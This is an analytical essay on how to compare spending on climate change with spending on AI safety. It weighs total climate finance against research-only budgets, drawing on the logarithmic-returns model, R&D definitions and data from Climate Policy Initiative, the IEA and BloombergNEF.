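# Comparing Spending on Climate Change and AI Risk: Research Budgets or Total Finance

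## The figures being compared and why the choice matters

The world put about $2 trillion into climate finance in 2024. Climate finance is the public and private money committed in a year to cutting greenhouse gas emissions or adapting to a warmer climate, and most of it goes on new equipment and infrastructure. AI safety is the effort to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through either misuse or loss of human control. Grants for AI safety came to some hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. People who argue that society neglects AI risk often compare these two figures.

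Critics object that the two sums are spent on different things. Climate finance mostly pays for wind farms, power grids and electric cars, while AI safety grants mostly pay for research. These critics would rather compare only research spending, which makes the climate figure much smaller. Governments spend about $55 billion a year on energy research, roughly 3% of the climate finance total.

The $2 trillion figure comes from Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research organisation that tracks climate finance. It reports that climate finance first passed $2 trillion in 2024 and estimates $2.1 trillion for 2025. In *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that public spending on energy research was $55 billion in 2025, down 2% from the year before, and that corporate spending was $160 billion in 2024. These research budgets are not a subset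 of the $2 trillion, because the climate total leaves out private research, and the energy research figures include work on fossil fuels.

The AI figure is the least certain of the three. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of grantmakers in the field, warns that its numbers are often best guesses from public information and that some money may appear under more than one funder. It counts only the published AI grants of Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and the bulletin's author does not know how much the unpublished ones add. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a total of over $1 billion for the year, but that covers every cause it supports.

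### The comparison in use

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has used the total for climate finance for years. In 2022 it cited Climate Policy Initiative's estimate for 2019/20, about $640 billion a year. By the time of 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more*, the newest estimate had almost doubled, to $1.265 trillion, and the organisation wrote of "over a trillion dollars" in annual funding. It moved climate change out of its list of the most pressing problems, partly because of this funding, but also because it thought that extreme warming had become less likely and that climate change was much less likely than AI, pandemics or nuclear war to cause human extinction.

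The same article gives two explicit ratios, neither of them about AI. 80,000 Hours put climate finance at more than 3,000 times the funding for work against factory farming, which is consistent with its figure of $410 million for that cause. It also put climate finance at about ten times the funding for biosecurity, which implies roughly $125 billion a year for biosecurity. That is presumably a broad total, like the one for climate, while the factory farming total looks much narrower. Some of the difference between the two ratios surely reflects real differences in funding, but some may come from what the compilers of each figure decided to include.

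An older answer on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to help others, compared $500 billion a year of climate-related financing with the $140 million that Open Philanthropy had given over all time to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its writer called the gap about 10,000-fold.

Dividing $500 billion by $140 million gives about 3,600, not 10,000. The periods don't match either, since the $500 billion is a yearly flow and the $140 million is everything a funder had ever given. If the $140 million had been given over five years, for example, the yearly average would be $28 million and the ratio would be nearly 18,000. A ratio of 10,000 requires AI spending of $50 million a year, which may be what the writer had in mind.

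Those slips are easy to repair, but two other features of the answer matter more for the choice of basis, the rule that decides which spending counts on each side. First, the AI figure covered a single funder while the climate figure was meant to cover the world, which makes the gap look too large. Second, the writer pointed out that only a little of the $140 million reached technical AI safety research, because most of it had gone to OpenAI, which had only a small safety team, and to CSET, a policy research centre with other priorities. That is a fair point, but the writer didn't apply the same filter to the $500 billion, where it would have excluded nearly all of the money.

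### Why an extra dollar depends on the total

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem already receives. 80,000 Hours uses it together with scale (how much solving the problem would improve lives) and tractability (whether extra work makes progress). Neglectedness matters because work on a problem has diminishing returns. The first people to work on it take the easiest and most valuable opportunities, so the 100,000th person will probably achieve less than the 100th did.

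How much less depends on the shape of the returns. The usual assumption is logarithmic, and the argument for it comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*. If *B* is the benefit from a field and *R* the resources invested in it, then

*B* = *k* log *R* + *c*

where *c* is a constant and *k* reflects how important and how tractable the field's problems are. An extra dollar adds the derivative of this, which is *k*/*R*. Every doubling of resources brings the same benefit, and each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. On this rule the 100th worker achieves a thousand times as much as the 100,000th.

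In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explains why a field might behave like this. The explanation assumes that the field contains many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, that hard problems are on average worth no more than easy ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. If researchers take the easiest problems first, they solve those that cost around $1 million each, then those around $10 million, then those around $100 million. Each group contains a similar number of problems and so yields a similar benefit, but costs ten times as much as the last.

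The result does not depend much on researchers choosing problems well. Cotton-Barratt also modelled people who know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. He took 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the logarithmic rule, the return on an extra unit of effort should fall to a fifth of its initial level as total investment rises from 200 to 1,000 units. In the model, it fell to about a quarter.

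Now compare two fields. The value of an extra dollar for AI safety, relative to an extra dollar for climate, is

(*k*<sub>AI</sub> / *k*<sub>climate</sub>) × (*R*<sub>climate</sub> / *R*<sub>AI</sub>)

The conclusion is proportional to the spending ratio, so for given values of *k*, a tenfold error in either *R* makes the conclusion wrong by a factor of ten. Such an error can also reverse a ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that climate change had fifty times the *k* of AI risk. An extra dollar would then do twice as much good in AI safety if the spending ratio were 100, but five times as much good in climate if the ratio were 10.

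This formula is only a rough guide. Cotton-Barratt himself expects returns to be higher than it predicts at the very start of a field and lower at the very end. He cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. AI safety is a young field by most standards. If its returns follow the square root of resources, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square root of *R*, so a tenfold error in the spending figure changes the estimate of that value by a factor of only about 3.2.

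Not all funders use the logarithm either. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Open Philanthropy treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, perhaps partly for convenience, but used a gentler curve for GiveWell, a charity evaluator. On that curve, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to *R* to the power 0.375, so a tenfold error in *R* changes the answer by a factor of about 2.4. The spending ratio still matters on gentler curves like this one, but a ratio in the thousands no longer means that a dollar achieves thousands of times more in one field than in the other.

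In the model, *R* is everything invested so far, but nearly everyone who makes the comparison uses one year's spending. If both budgets grow exponentially at the same rate, this does not affect the comparison, because the accumulated totals have the same ratio as the yearly ones. If AI safety funding has been growing faster, the accumulated totals differ by a larger ratio than the yearly ones.

*k* and *R* also have to describe the same activity. Someone who narrows *R* from all climate finance to energy research should narrow *k* too, from the value of dealing with climate change by every means to the value of what research can still contribute. Dividing the importance of the whole problem by the research budget alone would greatly overstate the value of an extra research dollar. I suspect a fair amount of the disagreement over neglectedness comes from people changing one without the other.

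The logarithmic formula does not settle which dollars belong in *R*. Cotton-Barratt assumes one-off problems that are not too similar to one another, which seems to favour the research basis, because it describes research much better than building the ten-thousandth solar farm. But he also applies the rule to production, where each doubling of output tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage. He explains this by assuming that the effort people put into learning to produce more efficiently grows in proportion to output, and to that extent building things is also a way of finding things out.

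### Where research ends and deployment begins

Comparing research budgets requires a definition of research. National statistical offices measure research and experimental development (R&D) using the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. An activity counts as R&D only if it is novel, creative, systematic and uncertain in its outcome, and if other people can transfer or reproduce its results.

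The definition covers basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in view; applied research, which seeks knowledge for a practical aim; and experimental development, which draws on existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes while adding to that knowledge. Experimental development is only one stage in bringing a product to market. It ends when the work no longer meets the five criteria, and it normally excludes work such as tooling up a factory.

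Demonstration, which means building and running the first full-scale examples of a technology, only partly counts as research. The OECD counts a technical demonstration that is an integral part of a research project, but not a "user demonstration", in which someone runs a prototype at or near full scale to inform policy or promote its use. For the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, which may consist almost entirely of existing technology and will also sell electricity, it counts only the extra cost that comes from the plant being experimental.

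The IEA uses a broader definition in its guide for governments that report energy budgets. It counts research, development and demonstration (RD&D), including demonstration projects of all kinds, which governments list separately where they can. It excludes deployment, meaning the selection and use of commercially available technology in normal operations, and tells governments to leave out deployment spending by state-owned companies too.

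| Activity | R&D under the OECD's rules | RD&D under the IEA's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Building and testing a prototype in order to improve it | Yes | Yes |
| First plant of a new type that also serves customers | Only the extra cost of the experiment | Yes, as demonstration |
| Running a prototype near full scale to promote its use | No | Yes, as demonstration |
| Routine testing against a standard | No | No |
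| Policy advice | No | No |
| Buying and running proven equipment | No | No |

Much AI safety work consists of tests, and the OECD's definition of R&D excludes routine tests even when research staff carry them out. Running an established set of safety tests on each new AI model would therefore not count, but inventing a new or substantially better testing method would. The definition also excludes close support to policymakers and legislators, although a study that gives them a thorough knowledge of some phenomenon can count. Limiting the comparison to R&D would thus reduce the AI figure too, though by a much smaller proportion than the climate figure.

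### The main positions

Defenders of the broad comparison argue that neglectedness depends on everything society does about a problem, so a dollar spent building a wind farm counts as much as a dollar spent designing one. Defenders of the narrow comparison reply that AI safety money mainly funds research, and that a donor deciding whether to fund more research needs to know how much is already under way.

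Another group would count only the money that people spend because of the risk. For an electric car, this is the incremental cost, the extra that a buyer pays over the price of the car they would otherwise have bought. A related proposal compares spending with need, since a field can be very large and still fall well short of what its problem requires. Climate Policy Initiative says that climate finance must reach at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, about three times its present level.

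People who favour a narrow count disagree about deployment subsidies, which are public support for installing a technology. Some exclude these subsidies because they pay for equipment that already works. Others include them because governments chose to pay them to cut emissions and bring down costs. On the AI side, some argue that grant totals miss most of the effort, because AI developers also fund safety work inside their own companies and seldom publish what they spend on it.

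## Comparing total with total

The case for comparing totals is that neglectedness depends on all the kinds of work that other people already fund. Funding a wind farm uses up an opportunity to deal with climate change, just as funding a laboratory does, so the next donor has to look for another.

Research alone also doesn't reduce emissions. A better solar cell reduces them only once somebody installs it, and people now install clean equipment on a huge scale. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) reports that renewables made up 95% of the generating capacity that the United States added in 2024, 83% in India and 77% in China. Counting only research would miss nearly all of the effort behind those figures.

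The same reasoning seems natural in medicine. Much of the money for malaria buys bed nets and drugs, while for a brain disease that nobody can treat, the money for fighting the disease itself goes to research. Anyone asking which disease the world neglects would surely include the spending on bed nets. If they compared only research budgets, the two diseases might look equally neglected, even though malaria patients can already get treatment.

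Defenders of the broad comparison think that AI safety resembles the brain disease. The field has few proven products to buy and install, so its research budget is more or less its total budget. On this view, it is fair to compare $2 trillion of climate finance with some hundreds of millions of dollars of AI safety grants, because each figure covers nearly all the work on the problem. Excluding deployment, such as wind farms, would remove most of the climate spending but hardly any of the AI safety spending.

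This argument works only if nearly all AI safety spending goes to research. If AI companies also spend large sums building safety measures into their products, using the research budget as the total makes the AI figure too low.

Even if the premise holds, part of the gap between the totals reflects how young the field of AI safety is. Spending on an untreatable disease stays low partly because there is no treatment to buy. However badly the world wanted a cure, it could not spend as much as it does on malaria until researchers found a drug worth manufacturing. AI safety likewise could hardly absorb $2 trillion a year at present, no matter how seriously governments took it, so a donor should not read the whole gap as a lack of concern.

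### What the $2 trillion buys

Climate finance came to $2,008 billion in 2024, according to Abraham and colleagues. Of this, $954 billion went to energy systems, mainly renewable power, $497 billion to transport, and $364 billion to buildings and infrastructure. The other $193 billion went to all other sectors, including water, industry, farming, forestry and waste. Large solar plants and onshore wind farms accounted for 27% of the total, or about $540 billion. Nearly 80% of the transport money, or close to a fifth of all climate finance, went to battery-electric vehicles.

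Two examples of individual entries come from Climate Policy Initiative's *The Methodology behind the Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), a set of slides on how the organisation compiles its figures. In one, a company put $87 million of its own money into a solar plant in India. In the other, South Korea's export-import bank lent $60 million for sewers in the Cambodian town of Ta Khmau to improve hygiene. The sewers count as climate finance because they fall under wastewater treatment, although climate change may not have been the main reason for building them.

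Most climate finance comes from people who expect something in return. In 2024, commercial banks and similar lenders supplied $572 billion, households $332 billion and companies $327 billion, while governments supplied $140 billion directly from their budgets. More than half of the total was debt, and only $134 billion, or 7%, was grants. Under the counting rules in Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), even a cheap loan counts at its full value, not just the value of its subsidy. Comparing totals therefore sets AI safety grants, which are never repaid, against climate money that often returns to its owner with interest. A defender of totals can fairly reply that a solar farm cuts emissions whether or not its owner makes a profit.

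The household figure includes $111 billion for electric vehicles and $87 billion for small solar systems, but families bought more than that. Climate Policy Initiative cannot record every electric car sale, so it multiplies the number of cars sold in each market by typical prices. It then uses typical loan sizes and the proportions of private and company buyers to divide the cost among those who supplied the money. If a family borrows most of the price of a car, the borrowed part is counted under banks, not households.

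China received $737 billion, or 37% of the total, and advanced economies received $822 billion. The least developed countries received $36 billion, less than 2%. Adaptation received $64 billion, or 3%, and another $36 billion went to projects that both cut emissions and help people adapt. For a donor who wants to help poor countries cope with floods and heat, the relevant spending is therefore far smaller than the world total. That total is a reasonable guide to whether society neglects climate change as a whole, but not to whether it neglects a particular part.

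Falling prices also make spending totals harder to interpret. The average cost of electricity over a solar panel's lifetime fell by around 90% between 2010 and 2024, so a dollar now buys roughly ten times as much solar electricity as it did in 2010. Growth in climate finance slowed to 6% in 2024, and Abraham and colleagues expect only about 2.5% for 2025, but the amount of equipment installed may be growing faster than either figure.

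The total also counts commitments, not payments. A commitment can be a signed financing contract or a board's approval of an investment programme. Payments may be spread over several years, exceed the commitment because of cost overruns, or never happen. Climate Policy Initiative accepts that payments would give a more accurate picture of any one year, but says it cannot get consistent data on them.

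In a growing field, each year's commitments exceed that year's payments. If the money committed in 2022, 2023 and 2024 had been paid in three equal yearly parts, starting in the year of the commitment, payments in 2024 would have been about $1.84 trillion, 8% below the headline figure. Buyers pay for many cars and heat pumps immediately, which makes the real gap smaller, while slow or cancelled projects make it larger. Either way, the gap hardly affects a comparison with a sum thousands of times smaller.

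Changes in coverage matter more, at least when comparing old ratios with new ones. The estimate for 2019/20 that 80,000 Hours cited in 2022 was about $640 billion a year. The current series gives $1,000 billion for 2019 and $1,021 billion for 2020, nearly 60% more for the same two years. The compilers have since added sources and revised their methods, including a much broader estimate of spending on energy efficiency in buildings. A good part of the apparent growth in climate finance since the older comparisons therefore comes from broader coverage.

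### What the total leaves out

Climate Policy Initiative's $2 trillion total excludes research and development costs for new technologies, investment in factories that make clean equipment, and feed-in tariffs. The 2026 edition follows the 2025 rules, since the organisation has not yet published the updated version.

Including these costs would count the same money twice. Suppose a solar farm costs $100 million to build, and the company that made the panels uses $3 million of that to recover its research costs and $10 million to recover the cost of its factory. A feed-in tariff then guarantees the owner a price for the electricity, and over the years the payments cover the original $100 million. Adding up the farm, the research, the factory and the tariff would give $213 million of climate finance for a farm that cost $100 million. Climate Policy Initiative counts only the $100 million spent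 on building the farm.

So the $2 trillion total already includes the manufacturer's research indirectly, as a small, unmeasured part of what customers pay, usually years after the scientists did the work. Adding the $160 billion that companies spend on energy research would count much of that money twice.

The reasoning is sound for companies that succeed. It is weaker for a start-up that spends $50 million on a new kind of battery and goes bankrupt before selling one, because no later customer pays for that research. Surviving companies may charge enough to cover their own failures, but they have no reason to cover those of bankrupt rivals. Similarly, a factory that sells panels at a loss does not recover its full cost. The total therefore misses some private spending, though it is hard to say how much.

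Climate Policy Initiative treats subsidies for buying an electric car differently from feed-in tariffs. It adjusts the price of the car for the subsidy. It reasons that the subsidy contributes directly to the purchase, whereas a tariff pays back an investment already made. For the total to be right, each purchase must be counted only once.

Several other exclusions have nothing to do with double counting:

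- Spending on fossil fuels is out, and so are efficiency upgrades at coal-fired power plants, because they may keep a polluting plant running for longer.
- Nuclear power is out because of continuing debate about its risks and benefits.
- Plug-in hybrid cars are out because their emissions depend on how people drive them.
- Guarantees and insurance are out because the money may never change hands, and sales of existing assets are out because they build nothing new.
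- Power grids are out unless a project connects only to renewable plants, which leaves just $1 billion of grid spending in the total.

Some of these gaps are large. Abraham and colleagues provisionally estimate that another $121 billion of grid spending in 2024 was relevant to climate, along with up to $102 billion for metro systems and $17 billion to $25 billion that households spent on adaptation. Including all of this would raise the total to about $2.25 trillion, so the headline figure is cautious by its compilers' own standards.

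Climate Policy Initiative is less cautious about electric cars, for which it counts the full cost of the vehicle. For energy efficiency in buildings and industry, it generally counts the extra spending on efficient new equipment, or the full cost of a refurbishment that saves energy. The $2 trillion therefore mixes two ways of counting, and the stricter one already applies to a large part of the spending on buildings.

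### How public research grants fit in

The rules are slightly inconsistent about research and development. A passage on excluded activities leaves out research and development costs for new technologies, with no mention of who paid for them. Another passage, on double counting, leaves out only *private* research and development.

The narrower wording fits the reasoning better. A company has to recover its research costs from customers, but if a government gives a university $10 million to study solar cells, the grant never becomes part of the price of a panel. Leaving the grant out therefore makes the total too low without preventing any double counting.

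Climate Policy Initiative does not appear to set a separate rule for public research grants. It lists "research and innovation initiatives" among the activities it tracks across several sectors, provided that their climate purpose is explicit, so some public research can enter the total. But its data come mainly from records of foreign aid, surveys of development banks, a database of climate funds, and commercial or industry databases of projects and sales, none of which is a record of national research budgets.

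A grant from an aid agency to a research institute abroad might well count, but a grant from an energy ministry to a laboratory at home probably would not. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance Data Dashboard* (2026) lists domestic public spending among the main gaps in the data, which also suggests that grants of the second kind are often missing.

The climate finance total probably includes little research spending. The category for work across sectors, which covers research along with policy advice, training, conservation and disaster planning, came to $86 billion in 2024, about 4% of climate finance. Some research may be counted under energy or another sector, but there is no sign that the total includes anything close to the $55 billion that governments spend on energy research.

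A complete climate total would therefore include most of that $55 billion, after subtracting spending on fossil fuels and whatever aid agencies have already reported. This would raise the $2 trillion by less than 3%, so counting public research makes almost no difference to a comparison of totals. Its omission matters a great deal for comparing research budgets, because the climate figure has to come from another source.

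### Totals from other organisations

The IEA and BloombergNEF, a company that researches energy markets, publish totals of similar size. Abraham and colleagues compare their own figures for 2024 with the IEA's, and the table below is a condensed version. The rows add up to a few billion dollars less than the totals, as they do in the original.

| Spending in 2024, $ billion | Climate Policy Initiative | IEA |
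|---|---|---|
| Renewable power and low-emission fuels | 899 | 780 |
| Nuclear and other clean power | Not counted | 72 |
| Energy storage | 51 | 57 |
| Power grids | 1 | 388 |
| Buildings and industry, mainly energy efficiency | 386 | 418 |
| Transport | 492 | 312 |
| Adaptation, land use, waste and other work | 176 | Not counted |
| Total without fossil fuels | 2,008 | 2,031 |

The totals differ by only about 1%, largely by coincidence. Climate Policy Initiative's figures are higher in some rows, by about $475 billion in total, and IEA's are higher in others, by about $500 billion, most of it for power grids. The transport figures differ because IEA counts only the incremental cost of efficient vehicles, while Climate Policy Initiative counts the full cost. IEA also records capital spending rather than commitments. Its total rises to $3.2 trillion if it includes fossil fuels.

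The IEA also leaves research out of its investment total. *Tracking energy investment*, which explains the agency's 2026 figures, lists research and development among the kinds of spending that the IEA excludes and analyses separately, along with operating and maintenance costs, the cost of financing, and mergers.

Climate totals mostly exclude operating costs, which makes them harder to compare with AI safety spending. The IEA's total leaves out the wages of the people who run and repair a wind farm, and Climate Policy Initiative likewise counts mainly investment in new projects and equipment. AI safety organisations own little equipment and spend much of their money on salaries. Including running costs would make the climate totals even larger, so leaving them out understates the spending gap that people cite when they argue that AI safety is the more neglected field.

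BloombergNEF's more recent figure puts investment in the energy transition at $2.3 trillion in 2025, up 8% from the year before, as RenewEconomy's *A record $A3.3 trillion was invested in the global energy transition* reports. According to New Energy World's *Global energy transition investment reaches $2.3tn in 2025* (2026), this covers renewable energy, electrified transport, power grids, energy storage and low-carbon fuels. BloombergNEF separately tracks investment in the clean energy supply chain, share purchases in climate technology companies, and finance for energy projects, which do not appear to be part of the $2.3 trillion. If so, the total excludes money for factories and start-ups, some of which pays for research.

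Transport is by far the largest item. BloombergNEF (2026) counts $893 billion for electric vehicles and charging equipment in 2025, 21% more than in 2024. That implies about $740 billion in 2024, when Climate Policy Initiative counted $497 billion for transport of every kind. Climate Policy Initiative's figure omits plug-in hybrids, which may explain part of the gap. Grids are another big difference. The trade article *Global Energy Transition Investment at $2.3T in 2025* reports that BloombergNEF counted $483 billion for grids in 2025.

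The 8% growth rate implies that BloombergNEF's total for 2024 was about $2.1 trillion. The three organisations' totals are therefore roughly the same, even though they disagree by hundreds of billions of dollars about individual items. Someone comparing totals can use any of them, because the resulting error is tiny next to the uncertainty in the AI figure.

### India's objection to the headline

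India's government criticises the $2 trillion figure for a different reason in *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*, a submission to the UN climate treaty's finance committee, which is preparing its own assessment of climate finance. Under the treaty, developed countries have promised to help developing countries pay for climate action. The current goal is $300 billion a year by 2035, within a wider ambition of $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. India worries that people who see the $2 trillion figure will think the world has already exceeded both.

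India points out that about 85% of the money never crossed a border. China alone spent $731 billion at home. India found that $58.7 billion, less than 3% of the total, moved from advanced economies to developing ones as grants or on easy terms, the part that most resembles climate finance under the treaty. This consists of $26.4 billion in cheap loans, $24.8 billion in grants and $7.5 billion in equity. About $7 billion of the $58.7 billion went to projects across several regions, so its final destination is uncertain.

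Abraham and colleagues cite a much higher OECD estimate of the help that developed countries provide, $136.7 billion for 2024, which includes some private money that public funds helped to attract. India has an interest in a low figure because it wants developed countries to pay more, but it is right that the headline figure does not measure progress towards their promise. India also explains how it reached its number, so anyone who prefers a looser definition can see what to add back.

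India's objection is about whether rich countries have kept a promise, so the origin of the money is central to it. The origin matters less for the comparison with AI safety, where a donor wants to know how much the world already does about climate change. A solar farm that a Chinese company builds in China reduces emissions as much as one that a German aid agency builds in Kenya, if both replace the same amount of coal power.

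India's figure may still be useful to donors who think mainly about charity and aid. Most of the $58.7 billion consists of gifts and loans on generous terms, so it resembles AI safety grants more than a bank loan for a solar farm does. The total is close to the $55 billion that governments spend on energy research, but the two figures measure different things.

### Could all of Alphabet's costs count as AI safety?

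If all spending that helps with climate change counts, a critic can argue that AI safety spending should be counted just as broadly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating costs of about $200 billion in 2022. The company presumably wants to avoid a global catastrophe, and its programmers try to make software do what people want, so the critic counts all of these costs as spending on AI safety in a broad sense. Alphabet alone would then match about an eighth of that year's climate finance, and a handful of other technology companies could close much of the remaining gap.

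People often reply that very few of Alphabet's employees work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, which is true but does not fully answer the objection. Most people who buy electric cars are not working on climate change either, yet total climate finance includes their cars. The critic accepts that safety researchers do a different job from other programmers, but denies that this is a reason to ignore everyone else.

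The climate total has never worked the way the critic suggests. Climate Policy Initiative counts money according to what it does. If an investment fund promises to reach net-zero emissions, the organisation checks whether each project helps to cut emissions or adapt to a warmer climate, rather than counting the fund's whole portfolio. It leaves out ordinary telecommunications networks and data centres unless they bring a direct climate benefit. The same rule would leave out most of what Alphabet does, such as selling advertisements and storing videos, but would count testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

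Climate Policy Initiative also leaves efficiency upgrades to coal plants out of its total, because they reduce emissions now but may prolong a plant's life. Similarly, work that makes AI software more reliable may prevent some accidents, but it also makes the software more useful and gives companies a reason to build more powerful versions. A compiler who was equally cautious about AI would leave much of this work out. Where to draw the line is disputed, since some methods for making AI systems follow instructions reduce certain risks while making the systems easier to sell.

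The objection does expose a problem with counting electric cars at full price. Buyers are mostly paying for a car, and only part of the price relates to the climate. If the full price counts anyway, an AI product that its developer has made safer should arguably count at its full cost too, including the large cost of training the model, but nobody compiles AI safety spending this way.

Anyone can check that a battery-electric car burns no petrol. No comparable test can show that an AI system is safe, so someone compiling the totals could not tell which AI products to count in full. This is a good reason to leave Alphabet's $200 billion out of the AI total, but it does not justify counting the whole price of the car in the climate total. To treat both sides alike, a defender of totals would do better to count only the extra cost of the electric car, as the IEA does, and only the extra cost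 of making the AI product safer.

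## Comparing research with research

Another way to treat the two fields alike, besides counting only extra costs, is to compare climate research with AI safety research, leaving out spending on wind farms and electric cars. Annual climate spending then falls from $2 trillion to between about $30 billion and $240 billion, depending mainly on whether company research is included.

### The argument from kind of work

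A better turbine blade can be used in every wind farm built afterwards, whereas building one wind farm adds only that farm's electricity. Suppose a research programme costs $54 million and makes new solar and onshore wind plants 0.1% cheaper. The world commits about $540 billion a year to large plants of these kinds, so the research would save about $540 million every year, repaying its cost ten times over in the first year. Spending the same $54 million on construction would add 0.01% to the plants built that year.

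According to the IEA, for example, governments paid for the early research on lithium-ion batteries in the 1970s, and the British government funded the first patent in 1981. Electric car makers worldwide now depend on that work. The agency also cites evaluations showing that several long-running American research programmes brought the US economy benefits worth at least three times their cost. Research on geothermal energy, wind power and efficient buildings returned several hundred dollars for each dollar spent.

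Those returns are averages over decades of work, including early discoveries that were probably the easiest to make, so the next dollar may return much less. The benefits counted are also mainly economic, such as lower fuel bills and higher sales of equipment, and don't include avoided warming. Still, if the effects of research are so large relative to its cost, it seems wrong to add research budgets to construction budgets as though a dollar had the same effect in both.

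Equipment, like research, can benefit people other than its owner. A solar farm that replaces coal power reduces emissions, which helps even people who never buy its electricity. Research differs from equipment in that people can keep using a discovery without paying for the research again.

This matters for the logarithmic model, in which an extra dollar is worth *k*/*R*. Comparing totals puts wind farms in *R*, so in the model, building more of them lowers the value of the next research dollar. But in the example above, building more plants makes the discovery worth more. If the world built half as many, the same 0.1% saving would be worth only $270 million a year. By this reasoning, deployment spending belongs in *k* for climate research, where it raises the value of an extra dollar.

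Deployment can also make research less valuable. Once existing technology has removed most emissions from electricity, a better solar cell may save money but has few emissions left to prevent. Heavy deployment makes some research more valuable and some less, and nobody can tell the net effect from the spending total alone. I think this is the best argument against simply putting $2 trillion in the denominator, though it does not show that deployment is irrelevant.

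Another argument is that research and construction have different limits. Building solar farms mostly takes capital, and as long as there is land and a grid connection, the next $1 billion buys about as much as the last. Research depends more on people and ideas. The IEA says that labour takes the largest share of spending early in a technology's development, while equipment takes a growing share later. If a field has few trained researchers, a sudden extra $1 billion may mostly raise their pay until more people can join.

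That argument supports comparing research with research, but it also suggests that dollars are the wrong unit. If one field pays its researchers twice as much as another, it can employ only half as many on the same budget. Large demonstration plants cause a similar problem, because a $500 million plant could easily employ fewer researchers than a $100 million laboratory.

Comparing only research budgets makes most sense for a donor who gives only research grants. Suppose she is choosing between funding a new battery chemistry and a method for detecting deception in AI models. She needs to know whether good battery chemists already have enough money, and she can learn very little about that from the total spent on electric cars last year. For a donor willing to fund anything that reduces a risk, research budgets cover only some of the options.

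Clean-energy research could also be short of money even though climate finance as a whole is large. The IEA wants governments to spend 0.1% of GDP on energy research, as its member countries did in 1980 after the oil crisis. They now spend less than 0.05%, so reaching the target would mean roughly doubling their budgets. A few countries, including France and Spain, already meet it if their contributions to EU programmes are counted. The IEA based the target on past spending, not on an estimate of when extra research stops being worthwhile, and its reasons include energy security and competitiveness as well as climate change.

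### What governments spend

The government figures come mainly from what member countries report to the IEA each year. They cover direct spending, most of it grants to research institutes and companies. The world total is about $55 billion, and the IEA estimates that 78% of the 2024 spending went to low-emission technologies, which gives about $43 billion. The IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* has an older figure of about $35.5 billion for 2022. Inflation and wider coverage probably account for part of the difference.

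Fossil fuel research makes up only part of the other 22%. IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) reports an average fossil fuel share of 5.7% in 2024 across the countries it tracks. The rest presumably includes spending that governments do not assign to a particular technology. China may also devote a larger share to fossil fuels than the countries that publish a breakdown.

The $43 billion probably includes nuclear research, since the IEA counts nuclear plants as low-emission power in its investment figures. Nuclear received about 20% of public energy research money in the agency's member countries in 2024. If the share is similar elsewhere, nuclear research comes to about $11 billion, and removing it leaves $32 billion. The lower figure is probably the better one to compare with the $2 trillion total, because Climate Policy Initiative leaves nuclear power out of that total.

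The IEA has since lowered its estimate. Its May 2026 investment report puts public energy research at $53 billion in 2024 and $49 billion in 2025. If the low-emission share is unchanged, the 2025 figure implies $38 billion of low-emission research instead of $43 billion. US cuts explain part of the fall from 2024 to 2025. Revisions may erase another part, because the figures for the EU's own budget are incomplete for both years and the IEA expects to revise them upward. The older $55 billion is therefore still reasonable to use, with an error of perhaps 10%.

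Much of the world total is also based on the agency's own estimates. China accounts for over a third of the total but does not report to the database. The United States has supplied no data for years after 2015, according to the notes to IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets* (2026). The agency has removed its estimates for the United States from the country tables but still uses some of them to calculate totals.

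Countries that do report follow somewhat different rules. Australia's submission leaves out its federal renewable energy agency, ARENA. Brazil requires oil and electricity companies to spend a minimum amount on research, and its submission counts this money as government spending. Such differences hardly affect the world total, but they make comparisons between countries risky.

### Company research and venture capital

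Companies spend about three times as much on energy research as governments do. The IEA estimates that companies spent more than $160 billion in 2024, based on their published accounts. Those accounts do not list research by technology, so the agency infers the energy part from what each company sells. For instance, if a company earns 30% of its revenue from power equipment, the agency assigns 30% of the company's research budget to power equipment unless it has better information.

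About half of the $160 billion comes from companies that supply energy or build energy infrastructure, including oil, gas and coal companies. Carmakers account for an estimated $85 billion, which includes research on fuel economy as well as electric cars. These two groups make up the whole figure, so it seems to leave out most energy research by steelmakers, cement companies, aircraft makers and shipping firms. The agency says these companies' accounts are not detailed enough to separate energy research from their other research.

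The $160 billion figure depends heavily on a judgement about what carmakers' engineers were working on. Industries that use energy, including carmakers, spent $350 billion on research of every kind in 2024, most of it on ordinary product development. Adding all of that to the energy suppliers' research would give about $430 billion, and counting only the suppliers would give about $80 billion, though neither extreme is sensible.

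The agency gives no low-emission share for company research. Applying the 78% share from government budgets would give $125 billion, but there is little reason to expect companies to divide their money the same way. Oil companies study how to produce oil, and a carmaker that improves a petrol engine reduces emissions per kilometre while helping keep petrol cars competitive.

Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in exchange for shares. Energy start-ups raised $27 billion in 2025, according to the IEA. Only some of this money pays for research. Early investments let a start-up test its technology while it builds a business, but later and larger ones may pay for a demonstration plant or a first factory. The IEA uses only the early investments when it estimates how much start-ups spend on research.

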